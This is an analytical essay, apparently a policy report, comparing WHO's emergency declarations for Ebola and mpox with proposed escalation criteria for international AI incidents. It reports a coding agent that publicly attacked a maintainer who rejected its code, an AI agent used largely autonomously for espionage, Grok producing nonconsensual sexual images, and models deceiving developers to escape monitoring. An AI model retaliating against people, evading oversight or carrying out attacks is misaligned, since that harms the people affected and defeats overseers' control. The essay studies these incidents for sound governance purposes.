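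The case for waiting was stronger in May than it looks now. New cases were falling in Guinea's forest region. Liberia had gone 21 days without a new case, and MSF moved its team there back to Guinea. The largest previous Ebola outbreak, in Uganda in 2000, had ended after infecting 425 people. But investigators were missing the cases in Sierra Leone, which confirmed its first on 26 May. On 21 June MSF declared the epidemic out of control, and by the end of the month its teams had counted more than 60 places where the virus was spreading.

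WHO staff had already raised the idea of declaring an emergency. On 4 June a scientist, Lucien Manga, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, that senior colleagues in Africa had proposed it. Briand answered the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to the director-general, Margaret Chan, warning that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

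The memo's forecast is hard to reconcile with its reasons for holding back. Officials who expected the virus to reach three more countries had largely accepted that the outbreak met the second part of the legal test. They held back because they feared angering the affected governments, damaging those countries' economies and possibly interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The economic worry was relevant, because the IHR ask the director-general to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. But under the definition, whether an event is an emergency does not depend on whether declaring it one would anger a government.

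WHO later denied that politics had played any part. In CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, WHO's spokeswoman blamed a misreading of the leaked documents. Internal talking points gave a different justification, that the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were so porous that spread among them didn't count. WHO wanted to see whether countries without that constant movement were at risk, and said this became clear only in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria. The argument doesn't fit the regulations, which refer to a risk to other states and make no exception for close neighbours. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its own emergency operations centre on 9 July, before Nigeria's case.

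The economic fears were better founded. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that people reacted to the declaration by restricting travel when they should have been sending staff and money. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), the report of an expert review committee, partly supports him. By April 2015 WHO had collected 570 reports or rumours of travel measures involving 69 countries, and the number jumped after the declaration. Most were harmless steps such as temperature checks, and only 41 appeared to interfere with travel. Countries introduced most of the 41 in October, two months after the declaration, when the first patients had fallen ill in the United States and Spain. Fear of the epidemic probably explains more of the serious restrictions than the declaration does.

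The Emergency Committee finally met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August and agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, citing transmission in all three capitals, infections among health workers and weak health systems. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August. By then, countries had reported 1,711 cases, of which 1,070 were confirmed, and 932 deaths (WHO, 2014). The first notice had reported one thirty-fifth as many cases. In MSF's view, everything that drove the resurgence in June had been present in March.

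Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in the Congo, told Cheng and Satter that "people died because things were not done". WHO replied that people confuse a declaration with the operational response, which it said had been strong from the start. The distinction is valid, but in its own documents, WHO had described a declaration as a way to mobilise foreign aid and put pressure on the affected governments, and it went two months without making one.

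### What the 2015 panels proposed

Two expert panels examined the response in 2015, and both condemned the delay. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO set up at the request of its member states, called the delay "significant and unjustifiable". It blamed unreliable data, difficult negotiations with governments and an organisation that was not used to challenging its members. Critics had also attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, which made it warier of declaring another. The panel thought warnings from experienced staff had either not reached senior leaders or not impressed them. The leaked memo shows that warnings did reach senior leaders, at least in June.

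The panel objected that a declaration was "a single binary decision", with nothing between an ordinary outbreak and a full international emergency. It proposed an intermediate level of alert, which would prompt other countries to prepare and commit resources earlier. The Emergency Committee would start meeting at that stage, and WHO would keep a list of vetted experts so it could assemble a committee quickly.

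In *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine recommended that WHO delegate responsibility for declaring emergencies to a standing emergency committee protected from political pressure. One panel member, Ashish Jha, told the Harvard Gazette that the delay in sounding the alarm was the "most egregious failure" (*An indictment of Ebola response*, 2015).

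The evidence from June 2014 suggests that officials hesitated more because they depended on the governments they would upset than because the only alarm they had was too drastic. A protected committee would address that dependence, whereas an intermediate alert would only give officials a less drastic option. In their memo, Briand and Fukuda treated even a committee meeting as a possible provocation, and the interim panel's plan made a meeting part of the intermediate stage. A milder alert would have been easier to issue, but the same officials would probably have resisted it for the same reasons.

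Others doubted that the rules were at fault. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) complained that WHO had failed to use authority it already had. The 2016 review committee agreed that the text of the regulations was sound and that countries and WHO needed to implement it. This seems right about the declaration itself, since Chan had the power to act in June 2014 and no rule made her wait until Ebola reached Nigeria.

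### The Congo, mpox and the limits of expert advice

Independent experts also hesitated during the next large Ebola outbreak. The Congolese government announced on 1 August 2018 that the disease had broken out in the conflict-ridden provinces of North Kivu and Ituri. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, convened the Emergency Committee in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time it advised against a declaration. At the April meeting the committee acknowledged that transmission had recently increased and could reach nearby countries, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *IHR Emergency Committee rules Ebola spread is serious* (2019). It issued a long list of public health advice instead of recommending a declaration.

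By the June meeting, infected travellers had carried the virus into Uganda. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but concluded that formal recommendations would not improve the response. It was judging what a declaration would achieve, although the criterion in the definition is whether the event might need a coordinated international response. The committee changed its advice on 17 July, days after a case appeared in Goma, a city of nearly two million people on the Rwandan border. Tedros declared the emergency that day, after more than 2,500 cases.

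Seven months later the committee reached the opposite result by the same kind of reasoning. WHO had lowered its assessment of the risk, but the committee was concerned that ending the emergency would reduce attention to the response, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). It also mentioned the country's measles and cholera outbreaks. These are humane reasons for keeping an emergency in place, but the label becomes less informative about the disease as committees more often base their decisions on its likely effects. This weakens Moon and colleagues' case for handing the decision to experts. Their proposed committee would have been permanent and more open, but its members would still have worried about consequences.

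On 23 July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine members of his committee opposed doing so and six were in favour. By then there had been more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths. No head of WHO had declared an emergency without the committee's support before, although Article 12 had always allowed it. The decision showed that the committee only advises and the director-general is responsible for the decision, so one person's judgement matters a great deal.

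### A new level, but at the top

The 2024 amendments did add a second level of emergency, above the existing one. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC involving a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
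- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves all of government and society.

The director-general first decides whether an event is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Because the definition of a pandemic emergency includes the phrase "high risk", WHO can declare one before hospitals are full. Doing so adds little legal force, because the amended articles on temporary recommendations, health products and assistance apply to both levels. The higher level is mainly useful as a signal, and it would not have helped in 2014, when WHO struggled to declare even a PHEIC.

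Countries never added the intermediate alert to the regulations. In 2015 WHO referred the idea to the review committee, which recommended developing an alert but thought the IHR did not need to change. In February 2020 the Emergency Committee for the Congo still noted "ongoing discussions" about an intermediate level. The amendments that countries adopted in 2024 include no alert level below a PHEIC, though the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* asked WHO to develop, and regularly review, a risk assessment approach to guide future declarations.

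WHO has informal substitutes. It grades emergencies internally, and by late March 2014 it had put the Guinean outbreak at the second of three grades. It also publishes risk ratings for different places. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) lists the risk as "very high" for the Congo, "high" for Uganda and for countries bordering either of them, and "low" for all other countries. The ratings let countries prepare according to their own exposure, which was part of what the interim panel wanted, but they don't have the legal effects of a declaration and attract far less notice.

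### The declaration of May 2026

Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May 2026, based on eight confirmed cases in Ituri and two in Kampala. In remarks published three days later (WHO, 2026), he said he was the first director-general to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. He had consulted the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers and cited the need for urgent action. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. Until then, countries had the provisional advice that WHO had attached to the declaration.

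The table compares this with the three earlier declarations.

| Outbreak | Announced | Emergency declared | Days between | Cases at declaration | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 22 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 139 | 1,711 | Unanimously in favour |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | More than 2,500 | In favour, after advising against it three times |
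| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | More than 16,000 | Nine against, six in favour |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | Met two days later and agreed |

WHO's speed in the last row overstates how quickly the world responded, because the virus had been spreading undetected since about February. Declaring the emergency without first holding a committee meeting saved only about two days. Far more of the improvement came from WHO's willingness to decide on limited evidence.

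WHO's written reasons for the declaration cover all three parts of the definition. The disease had spread internationally, since two infected travellers had already reached Uganda. The outbreak needed international coordination, partly because nobody knew its extent. To show that the event was extraordinary, WHO listed "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections and their geographic spread, and a limited understanding of how the known cases were connected. By contrast, the interim panel had counted missing and conflicting data among the causes of the delay in 2014.

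WHO had specific evidence suggesting that many cases had gone undetected. This mattered because early information about almost every outbreak is poor, so uncertainty alone would be a weak reason to declare an emergency. Most of the first samples had tested positive, though this could partly reflect which patients doctors chose to test. The two patients in Kampala were stronger evidence, because two unconnected travellers would have been very unlikely to carry the virus to the same distant city if only eight people in Ituri had been infected. WHO also cited clusters of deaths in several health zones.

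Case counts soon supported the inference. By 20 May the Congo had 51 confirmed cases, and the two countries together had almost 600 suspected ones. Some of the increase came from people looking harder for cases in an outbreak that already existed.

### What reform changed, and what it left alone

The speed of the 2026 declaration came from a change in WHO's attitude rather than from the 2024 amendments. The route that Tedros took had always been in Article 12, and the amendments barely changed that paragraph. Chan could have taken the same route in June 2014 if the West African governments had agreed, and could have convened the committee if they hadn't. By 2026, the 2015 panels had made delay embarrassing, and the mpox decision had shown that a director-general could act without the committee's endorsement.

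Ebola's reputation had changed too. In early 2014, many specialists thought of it as a disease of remote forests that died out on its own. By 2026, everyone involved remembered the West African epidemic, and WHO's declaration referred to the 2018–19 epidemic in the same two Congolese provinces. The lack of an approved vaccine or treatment also made it easier to argue for a declaration. One fast decision about a notorious disease is limited evidence of how WHO would handle an unfamiliar one.

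Reforms did little to reduce the penalties countries face for reporting outbreaks, which had worried WHO's staff in 2014. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel wanted options for sanctions against countries that impose unjustified restrictions, and insurance payments to soften the economic damage of reporting an outbreak. The 2016 review committee rejected sanctions as inappropriate and of little value. WHO's advice against travel restrictions was still not binding in May 2026.

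The quick route also depends on candid governments. Tedros thanked the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" in assessing the risk to others. In 2014, by contrast, Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, according to WHO documents, and one WHO expert believed the aim was to reassure foreign mining workers. The Guinean government said it had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak. MSF reports that Sierra Leone also told WHO to count only laboratory-confirmed deaths. If the Congo had done the same in 2026, WHO would have known about the eight confirmed cases in Ituri but not the 246 suspected ones.

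## Setting the triggers for an AI emergency

WHO could declare the 2026 Ebola emergency on the basis of ten confirmed cases partly because its officials could fill gaps in the evidence with decades of experience of the disease. Nobody has comparable experience of AI emergencies, so governments would need to agree beforehand on triggers, the conditions that require or allow someone to declare an emergency. If the triggers are too demanding, the declaration will come after most of the damage, but if they are too sensitive, governments will stop responding.

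### What a trigger can depend on

Some triggers require confirmed harm, such as a number of deaths. Officials can easily defend these in public by pointing to the victims. But the theft of a dangerous model's weights may hurt nobody for months. A trigger based on dangerous events would catch the theft on the first day, but it would also cause more false alarms, since most such events won't end in disaster. The International Health Regulations (IHR) use this kind of trigger for four diseases, for which countries must report even a single case.

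A numerical trigger is quick to apply if someone has collected the figures. A trigger based on judgement works better for events that nobody foresaw, but it also lets other considerations influence the decision, such as the fear of offending West African governments in 2014.

A regime also has to decide whether to judge each event alone or together with similar ones. A complaints office can handle a case in which a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice, but the same advice to 100,000 people could be an emergency, and nobody will notice it by reading one conversation at a time. The regime can have one level of alarm or several, including a mild one of the kind that the International Health Regulations (IHR) lack.

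In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) combine these options in one procedure. They compared AI laws with the rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, banking, aviation and other fields, and cut 27 candidate criteria to eight. They dropped intent, for example, because responders rarely know in the first hours whether somebody caused the incident deliberately.

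### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Assessors apply the criteria to an incident in order and stop when one determines the outcome. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, and is the closest equivalent to a declaration. "Alert" means sending other countries information or offering help. "Discard" means no international action, though national authorities may still act.

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? Assessors record high, medium or low confidence, and low confidence leads to further investigation instead of an immediate discard.
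2. **Scope.** Does the system belong to an excluded field? The framework excludes none, although the EU AI Act leaves out military and national security uses.
3. **Immediate danger.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One "yes" means escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
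4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of deployment or user, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. Assessors add up the harm from related incidents and treat them as one.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, which range from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms? If so, how severe is it on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic)? Level 4 or 5 in any single category means escalation.
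6. **Spread.** Has the incident caused confirmed harm in two or more countries? If so, assessors escalate. If harm is still spreading across borders, they escalate when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
7. **Permanence.** Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others, even though the incident itself has stopped spreading? If so, assessors escalate.
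8. **Near miss.** Did the world narrowly avoid harm at level 4 or 5, through a fault that could affect other developers or countries? If so, assessors send an alert. Otherwise they discard the incident.

The third criterion comes early because it covers events where time to intervene is short, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The wording on shutdown is usefully strict, since a developer that only believes it could stop a system has not confirmed that it can. But the wording needs an exception or a separate rule for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can never shut down the copies on other people's computers, so the criterion, read literally, would lead to escalation in every incident involving one.

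The sixth criterion has a similar problem. Two small losses caused by the same faulty shopping agent, to people in different countries, would count as "confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions". Assessors would presumably exclude such a case because the criterion's heading refers to the need for international coordination, but a treaty would have to make that need an explicit requirement.

For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea published in 1974 by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. When an action can't be undone and its effects are uncertain, keeping the option to choose differently later has a value of its own. Assessors therefore start from the worst estimate of permanent damage that the first reports allow, and lower it as evidence arrives. They consider separately whether anyone can stop the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical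 state and repair the wider damage to society. If someone poisons a model's training data, for example, the developer might block the source within hours but still need to retrain the whole model.

### The test on ten incidents

The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to hypothetical variations on them. The table gives the deciding criterion for each of the documented incidents.

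| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | Escalate | Harm |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2026 | Escalate | Spread |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, 2025 onwards | Escalate | Spread |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, 2024–2026 | Escalate | Harm |
| Poisoning of AI training data by a related Russian network, from 2024 | Escalate | Harm |
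| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, 2025 | Discard | Cause |
| Israeli military targeting systems, 2024 | Discard | Scope |
| School shooting in British Columbia, 2026 | Discard | Cause |

The two alerts are the most persuasive results. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook secured the database within hours. The known harm was small, so a rule based on harm alone would not have triggered an alert, even though other platforms needed to hear about the event. In the other case, the coding agent researched the maintainer who had rejected its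 code and published a post accusing them of bias. The post hurt one person, but it would be serious if many agents retaliated against people who refused them.

The decisions to discard cases are less convincing. Assessors dropped the Israeli case because it was military, even though the framework's stated scope excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues, who rate the case as probably the most severe of the ten, suggest referring such cases to another body. (The Israeli military disputes reports that its officers barely reviewed the targets that AI selected.) In the Indian case, no public evidence showed that the suspect had used AI, and the police and OpenAI held the records that might settle the question. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status. That would be much better than a discard when the suspected weapon is a poison.

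Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers chose them to cover different types of risk, so the five escalations don't show how often real incidents would reach that level. Because the sample contains few trivial incidents, the test can't show how many false alarms the framework would produce. Assessors also worked with facts that came out over months, far more than an official would have had on the first day.

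The results also depend on the assessors' judgement, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper gives two accounts of the Grok case. In one passage, the case meets the harm criterion once the assessors add up the images. In the detailed results, the combined harm reaches only level 3, and the case meets the spread criterion instead. If one team can score the same incident in two ways, officials in different countries will also score incidents differently.

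### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The group had built its own software to direct the agent. Claude Code worked largely by itself to search for targets, find weaknesses, write attack code and extract data. Human operators stepped in at a few key points. Anthropic then disrupted the campaign.

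The assessors had high confidence that AI was a cause, and the case was in scope. None of the three immediate dangers applied, because nobody had sought help with a weapon of mass destruction or taken the model's weights, and Anthropic could still cut off access. The assessors found no earlier pattern. The harm fell under infrastructure damage and privacy, and they scored it at level 4 because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries. That score was enough to escalate the case, so they did not reach the criterion on spread.

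This seems the right result, but it depends on one company's account. Anthropic developed the model, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not verify its central claims. The framework records confidence that AI was involved, but has no good way to record doubt about how much the AI did without human direction. That matters because governments would respond differently to a skilled hacking team with a new tool than to a system that can run a campaign alone.

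### The Grok images

In January 2026, thousands of users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak, Grok made about 6,700 an hour. The victims included children, and nearly 10% of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered showed minors.

The assessors again had high confidence that AI was a cause. They found no immediate danger, since xAI could have switched the feature off at any time. At the fourth criterion they found a pattern of similar requests to the same system, so they treated the images as one incident. The harm fell under malicious content, civil rights and privacy. It scored level 3 in several categories, one level short of escalation. But the assessors escalated the case at the sixth criterion because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. The seventh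 criterion gave them another reason to escalate, since nobody can take back images that have spread online.

The level 3 score shows two faults in the severity scale. Its upper levels describe tangible damage, so humiliation and distress score low. Assessors score each category separately, so substantial harm in three categories is never rated as severe. The scale also gives the same score whether the victims are adults or children, although the law treats such images of children very differently. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the score when the victims belong to a vulnerable group.

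The criterion that did work depended on a dozen regulators already having acted. Investigations are good evidence of harm across borders, but they come late. At the peak rate, each day spent waiting for them would have meant about 160,000 more images. A faster trigger could have used the number of such images per hour, which xAI could have measured.

### Harm thresholds in the law

Gomez and colleagues draw four criticisms of existing rules from this exercise. The rules take effect only after harm is confirmed, treat each incident separately, use legal terms that nobody can test quickly, and assume that every incident has a beginning and an end. The statutes support the first three criticisms fairly well.

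In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which is reportable even without an injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

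Gomez and colleagues quote a broader version in which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That wording comes from the chapter protecting whistleblowers, and the chapter on reporting omits property damage. If thieves used stolen weights to commit $500 million of fraud and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion limit reporting less than they appear to, because they define "catastrophic risk", which is just one route to a reportable incident. A loss of control that injures a single person is also reportable.

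The paper also says that the espionage campaign crossed a red line under the Californian law, but the law's text doesn't support this. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it lacks meaningful human oversight and threatens harm on the scale of those figures, and the spies had human operators at key points. The law also wasn't yet in force.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also mostly covers harm that has already happened. Three of its four outcomes are deaths and injuries, disrupted infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. This criticism applies less to the Code of Practice, whose signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

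The Act's fourth outcome is an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer who finds an anomaly in the logs can't apply that test. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. The European Commission drafted guidance in September 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. The proposal to postpone the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 has since become law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

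Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for the legal terms before an incident happens. A recent change to the AI Act provides one, perhaps unintentionally. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. If the Grok case happened again, assessors could ask whether the system had made such images, which is much easier to answer than whether it had infringed fundamental rights.

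Neither law has a rule for adding up related incidents. California's thresholds apply to harm "arising from a single incident", and the European definition lacks the OECD's phrase about a series of events. Under the Code, near misses reach the AI Office mainly as background to reports on serious incidents, in some cases as late as 60 days after the incident is over.

### Who can see what

Requiring confirmed harm is a particular problem because of what Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. Developers see the dangerous event but not its consequences, while the police or a hospital may see the victims without knowing that a model was involved. If the law requires both the dangerous event and the harm, neither side has enough to report.

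Before the British Columbia shooting, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity. It didn't alert the police because the conversations fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. ChatGPT didn't cause the shooting, so the assessors were right to discard it as an AI incident. But the only organisation that had seen the warning signs was applying a threshold that no government had set.

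A trigger for developers should therefore depend on things they can observe, such as an answer their model gave or a file that left their network. Relying on developers is also a reason to make reports compulsory, because the companies with the earliest evidence have the least incentive to share it. Developer triggers don't work for every threat. Three of the four linked incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced the campaign together, so they would also need a way to start the process.

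### A rule for when to declare

How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an event is a real emergency, L the loss that declaring would avoid if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm. Declaring brings an expected benefit of p × L, so officials should declare when

p × L > C.

Dividing by L gives the lowest probability that justifies a declaration, C/L. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a false alarm costs $100 million and that declaring a real emergency would avoid $10 billion in losses. Officials should then act at a probability of 1%. (Strictly, the false alarm happens only with probability 1 − p, so the right-hand side should be slightly smaller. The difference hardly matters when p is low.)

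This is why the framework's third criterion can be met before any harm occurs. If a declaration could prevent much of an enormous loss, even a small probability of that loss is enough to justify one. But L includes only the loss that a declaration would prevent, and the Bundibugyo epidemic kept growing for months after WHO quickly declared an emergency. If nobody can act on a declaration, L is close to zero, however terrible the event.

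Officials usually face a slightly different choice, between declaring now and waiting for better evidence. The cost of waiting depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by

2^(d/T).

Reported Ebola cases in West Africa rose from 49 at WHO's first notice to 1,711 at its emergency declaration, an average doubling time of about 27 days. Growth was far from steady and investigators missed many cases, but 28 days is close enough for an illustrative epidemic. The table compares this epidemic with a hypothetical software incident in which the number of compromised computers doubles every six hours.

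| Delay | Harm multiplied by: epidemic | Harm multiplied by: software incident |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.01 | 2 |
| 1 day | 1.03 | 16 |
| 2 days | 1.05 | 256 |
| 3 days | 1.08 | 4,096 |
| 28 days | 2 | No longer meaningful |

The last entry has no number because growth stops when the incident runs out of vulnerable computers, probably long before that.

Suppose that each event has a 10% chance of being a real emergency, that a real one would cause $100 million of harm if countries acted today, and that a false alarm costs $20 million. A conclusive test takes two days. In the epidemic, waiting would add about $5 million of harm if the emergency is real, or an expected $0.5 million. That is far less than the cost of a false alarm, so officials should wait for the test. In the software incident, waiting would add about $25.5 billion, or an expected $2.55 billion, so they should declare an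 emergency at once. The decisions differ only because harm doubles faster in the software incident.

Declaring an emergency over the software incident would still be right if a false alarm were much more expensive. For example, C might be $1 billion if a declaration meant suspending a model that many businesses rely on. The result is more sensitive to an error in the estimated speed of spread. With a doubling time of one day, a two-day wait would add an expected $30 million, which justifies a $20 million false alarm but not a $1 billion one. Responders would also find the doubling time the hardest quantity to measure. Gomez and colleagues note that no established method exists for tracking how an AI incident spreads, whereas epidemiologists rely on surveillance networks that took decades to build.

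The harm from some AI incidents grows steadily instead of doubling. If Grok had kept making images at its peak rate, a two-day delay would have added about 320,000 images, and a four-day delay about 640,000. That is a strong reason to act quickly, but it differs from the reason in the table, which is based on doubling.

The calculation is more useful before a crisis than during one, when a committee won't be able to estimate p precisely and shouldn't try. It can help decide in advance which kinds of event need little proof before a declaration and which can wait for a test. Doing it early also keeps political pressure out of the decision, because nobody yet knows which government or company a declaration will embarrass.

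### Alarms that lose their credibility

If officials declared an emergency whenever the probability of one reached 10%, about nine in ten of those borderline declarations would be wrong. Governments would soon stop paying attention, and criticism could make officials too cautious the next time, as it did at WHO after H1N1 influenza.

The decision rule can count lost credibility as part of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes governments 5% less effective in the next real emergency, when their response would otherwise avoid $1 billion in losses. The false alarm then costs an extra $50 million. This doesn't change the decision in the illustrative software incident, because waiting is so expensive. It matters more in slow incidents, where officials usually have time to wait for evidence.

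Graded alerts are better than relying on a declaration alone. A request for other countries to check their systems might cause a hundredth as much disruption as a declaration. It would prevent less harm, but it would be worth sending at a much lower probability of an emergency. An alert marked "probable" would also be easier to withdraw. Some officials would resist sending even that, as WHO officials probably would have in June 2014, so countries need to send alerts often enough to make them routine.

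### Numbers that companies can game

A fixed threshold gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. If the threshold is 50 injuries, a developer might report two incidents with 30 injuries each as unrelated, or avoid counting injuries at all. Companies can also exploit a vague standard by interpreting "serious" in their own favor, but a fixed number lets them know exactly how much harm they can report without triggering an emergency.

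Counting incidents with a shared cause together removes much of the benefit of splitting them. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms already do this for computer failures within a six-month period. The rules also combine several measures, including the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the number of countries involved. A combination of measures is harder to manipulate than a single figure.

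Time windows can also exclude related incidents when one is discovered late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a related incident in the week of the discovery would have fallen outside the framework's 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in the Russian campaign, where analysts connected the incidents months or years later. The window should reopen when new evidence links old incidents, so that developers don't benefit from searching slowly.

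Numerical thresholds do the least harm when they can require action but not prevent it. Someone must then consider declaring an emergency if an incident passes the threshold, but officials can still declare one below it on their own judgement. This means a developer gains very little by keeping its count just under the threshold.

### Harms without a starting event

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000, and a milder potential in one in 50 to one in 70. Neither company's figures measure how many people chatbots have harmed, since some of these users would be unwell anyway and Anthropic assessed potential rather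 than actual harm. But both companies operate worldwide, and hospitalisations and deaths have occurred.

This is the fourth weakness that Gomez and colleagues identify. Psychological dependence on AI has no clear start or obvious end, and it always crosses borders, so it would justify escalation indefinitely under their sixth criterion. Declaring a permanent emergency would help nobody, but ignoring the harm because it is permanent would be worse.

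One proposal is to monitor for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and raises the alarm when losses go outside their usual range. For a chatbot, the trigger might be a sudden rise in the share of users showing signs of crisis, perhaps after an update. A hypothetical rise in OpenAI's figure from 0.07% to 0.10% in a month would mean more than 200,000 additional people showing these signs, and other countries would want to know at once.

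Companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic use different categories and methods, and they have published occasional studies instead of a continuous series. Each company also decides for itself what level is normal. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue for starting with provisional definitions and improving them with use. That seems sensible, because finding the right baseline requires collecting data.

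Measuring harm against a baseline is also dangerous because it treats the existing level as acceptable. A rate that rose by 3% a month would never look abnormal, yet it would double in about two years. Anthropic's researchers found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Regulators would therefore need a fixed ceiling as well as an alarm for sudden changes. They should set the ceiling through ordinary regulation, with clinical advice and time for debate, and leave the emergency system to deal with spikes.

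## Choosing who receives warnings and who declares

Someone has to receive warnings about AI incidents, and someone needs the authority to declare an emergency. WHO does both for disease outbreaks. No organisation does either for AI, but there are several candidates: a United Nations body, the network of national AI institutes, a direct channel between the United States and China, or an existing agency with a wider mandate. None is strong on all the requirements. The chosen body or channel would have to act quickly, understand the technology, get answers from developers, and keep working when its most powerful members fell out. Governments with no part in running it would also have to trust it.

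### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents but have published very few details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and the United States kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

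The White House announced an agreement five days later, after the two presidents met in Washington, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. Each government gave the channel a single sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Americans used the term "SI incidents", from President Trump's preferred "super intelligence", and the Chinese used "AI incidents". Neither government defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

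In a speech on 10 November, Bessent repeated that the two sides had agreed to set up the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development and would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. Neither government has announced which events would trigger a call, which office would answer or how quickly it would have to reply.

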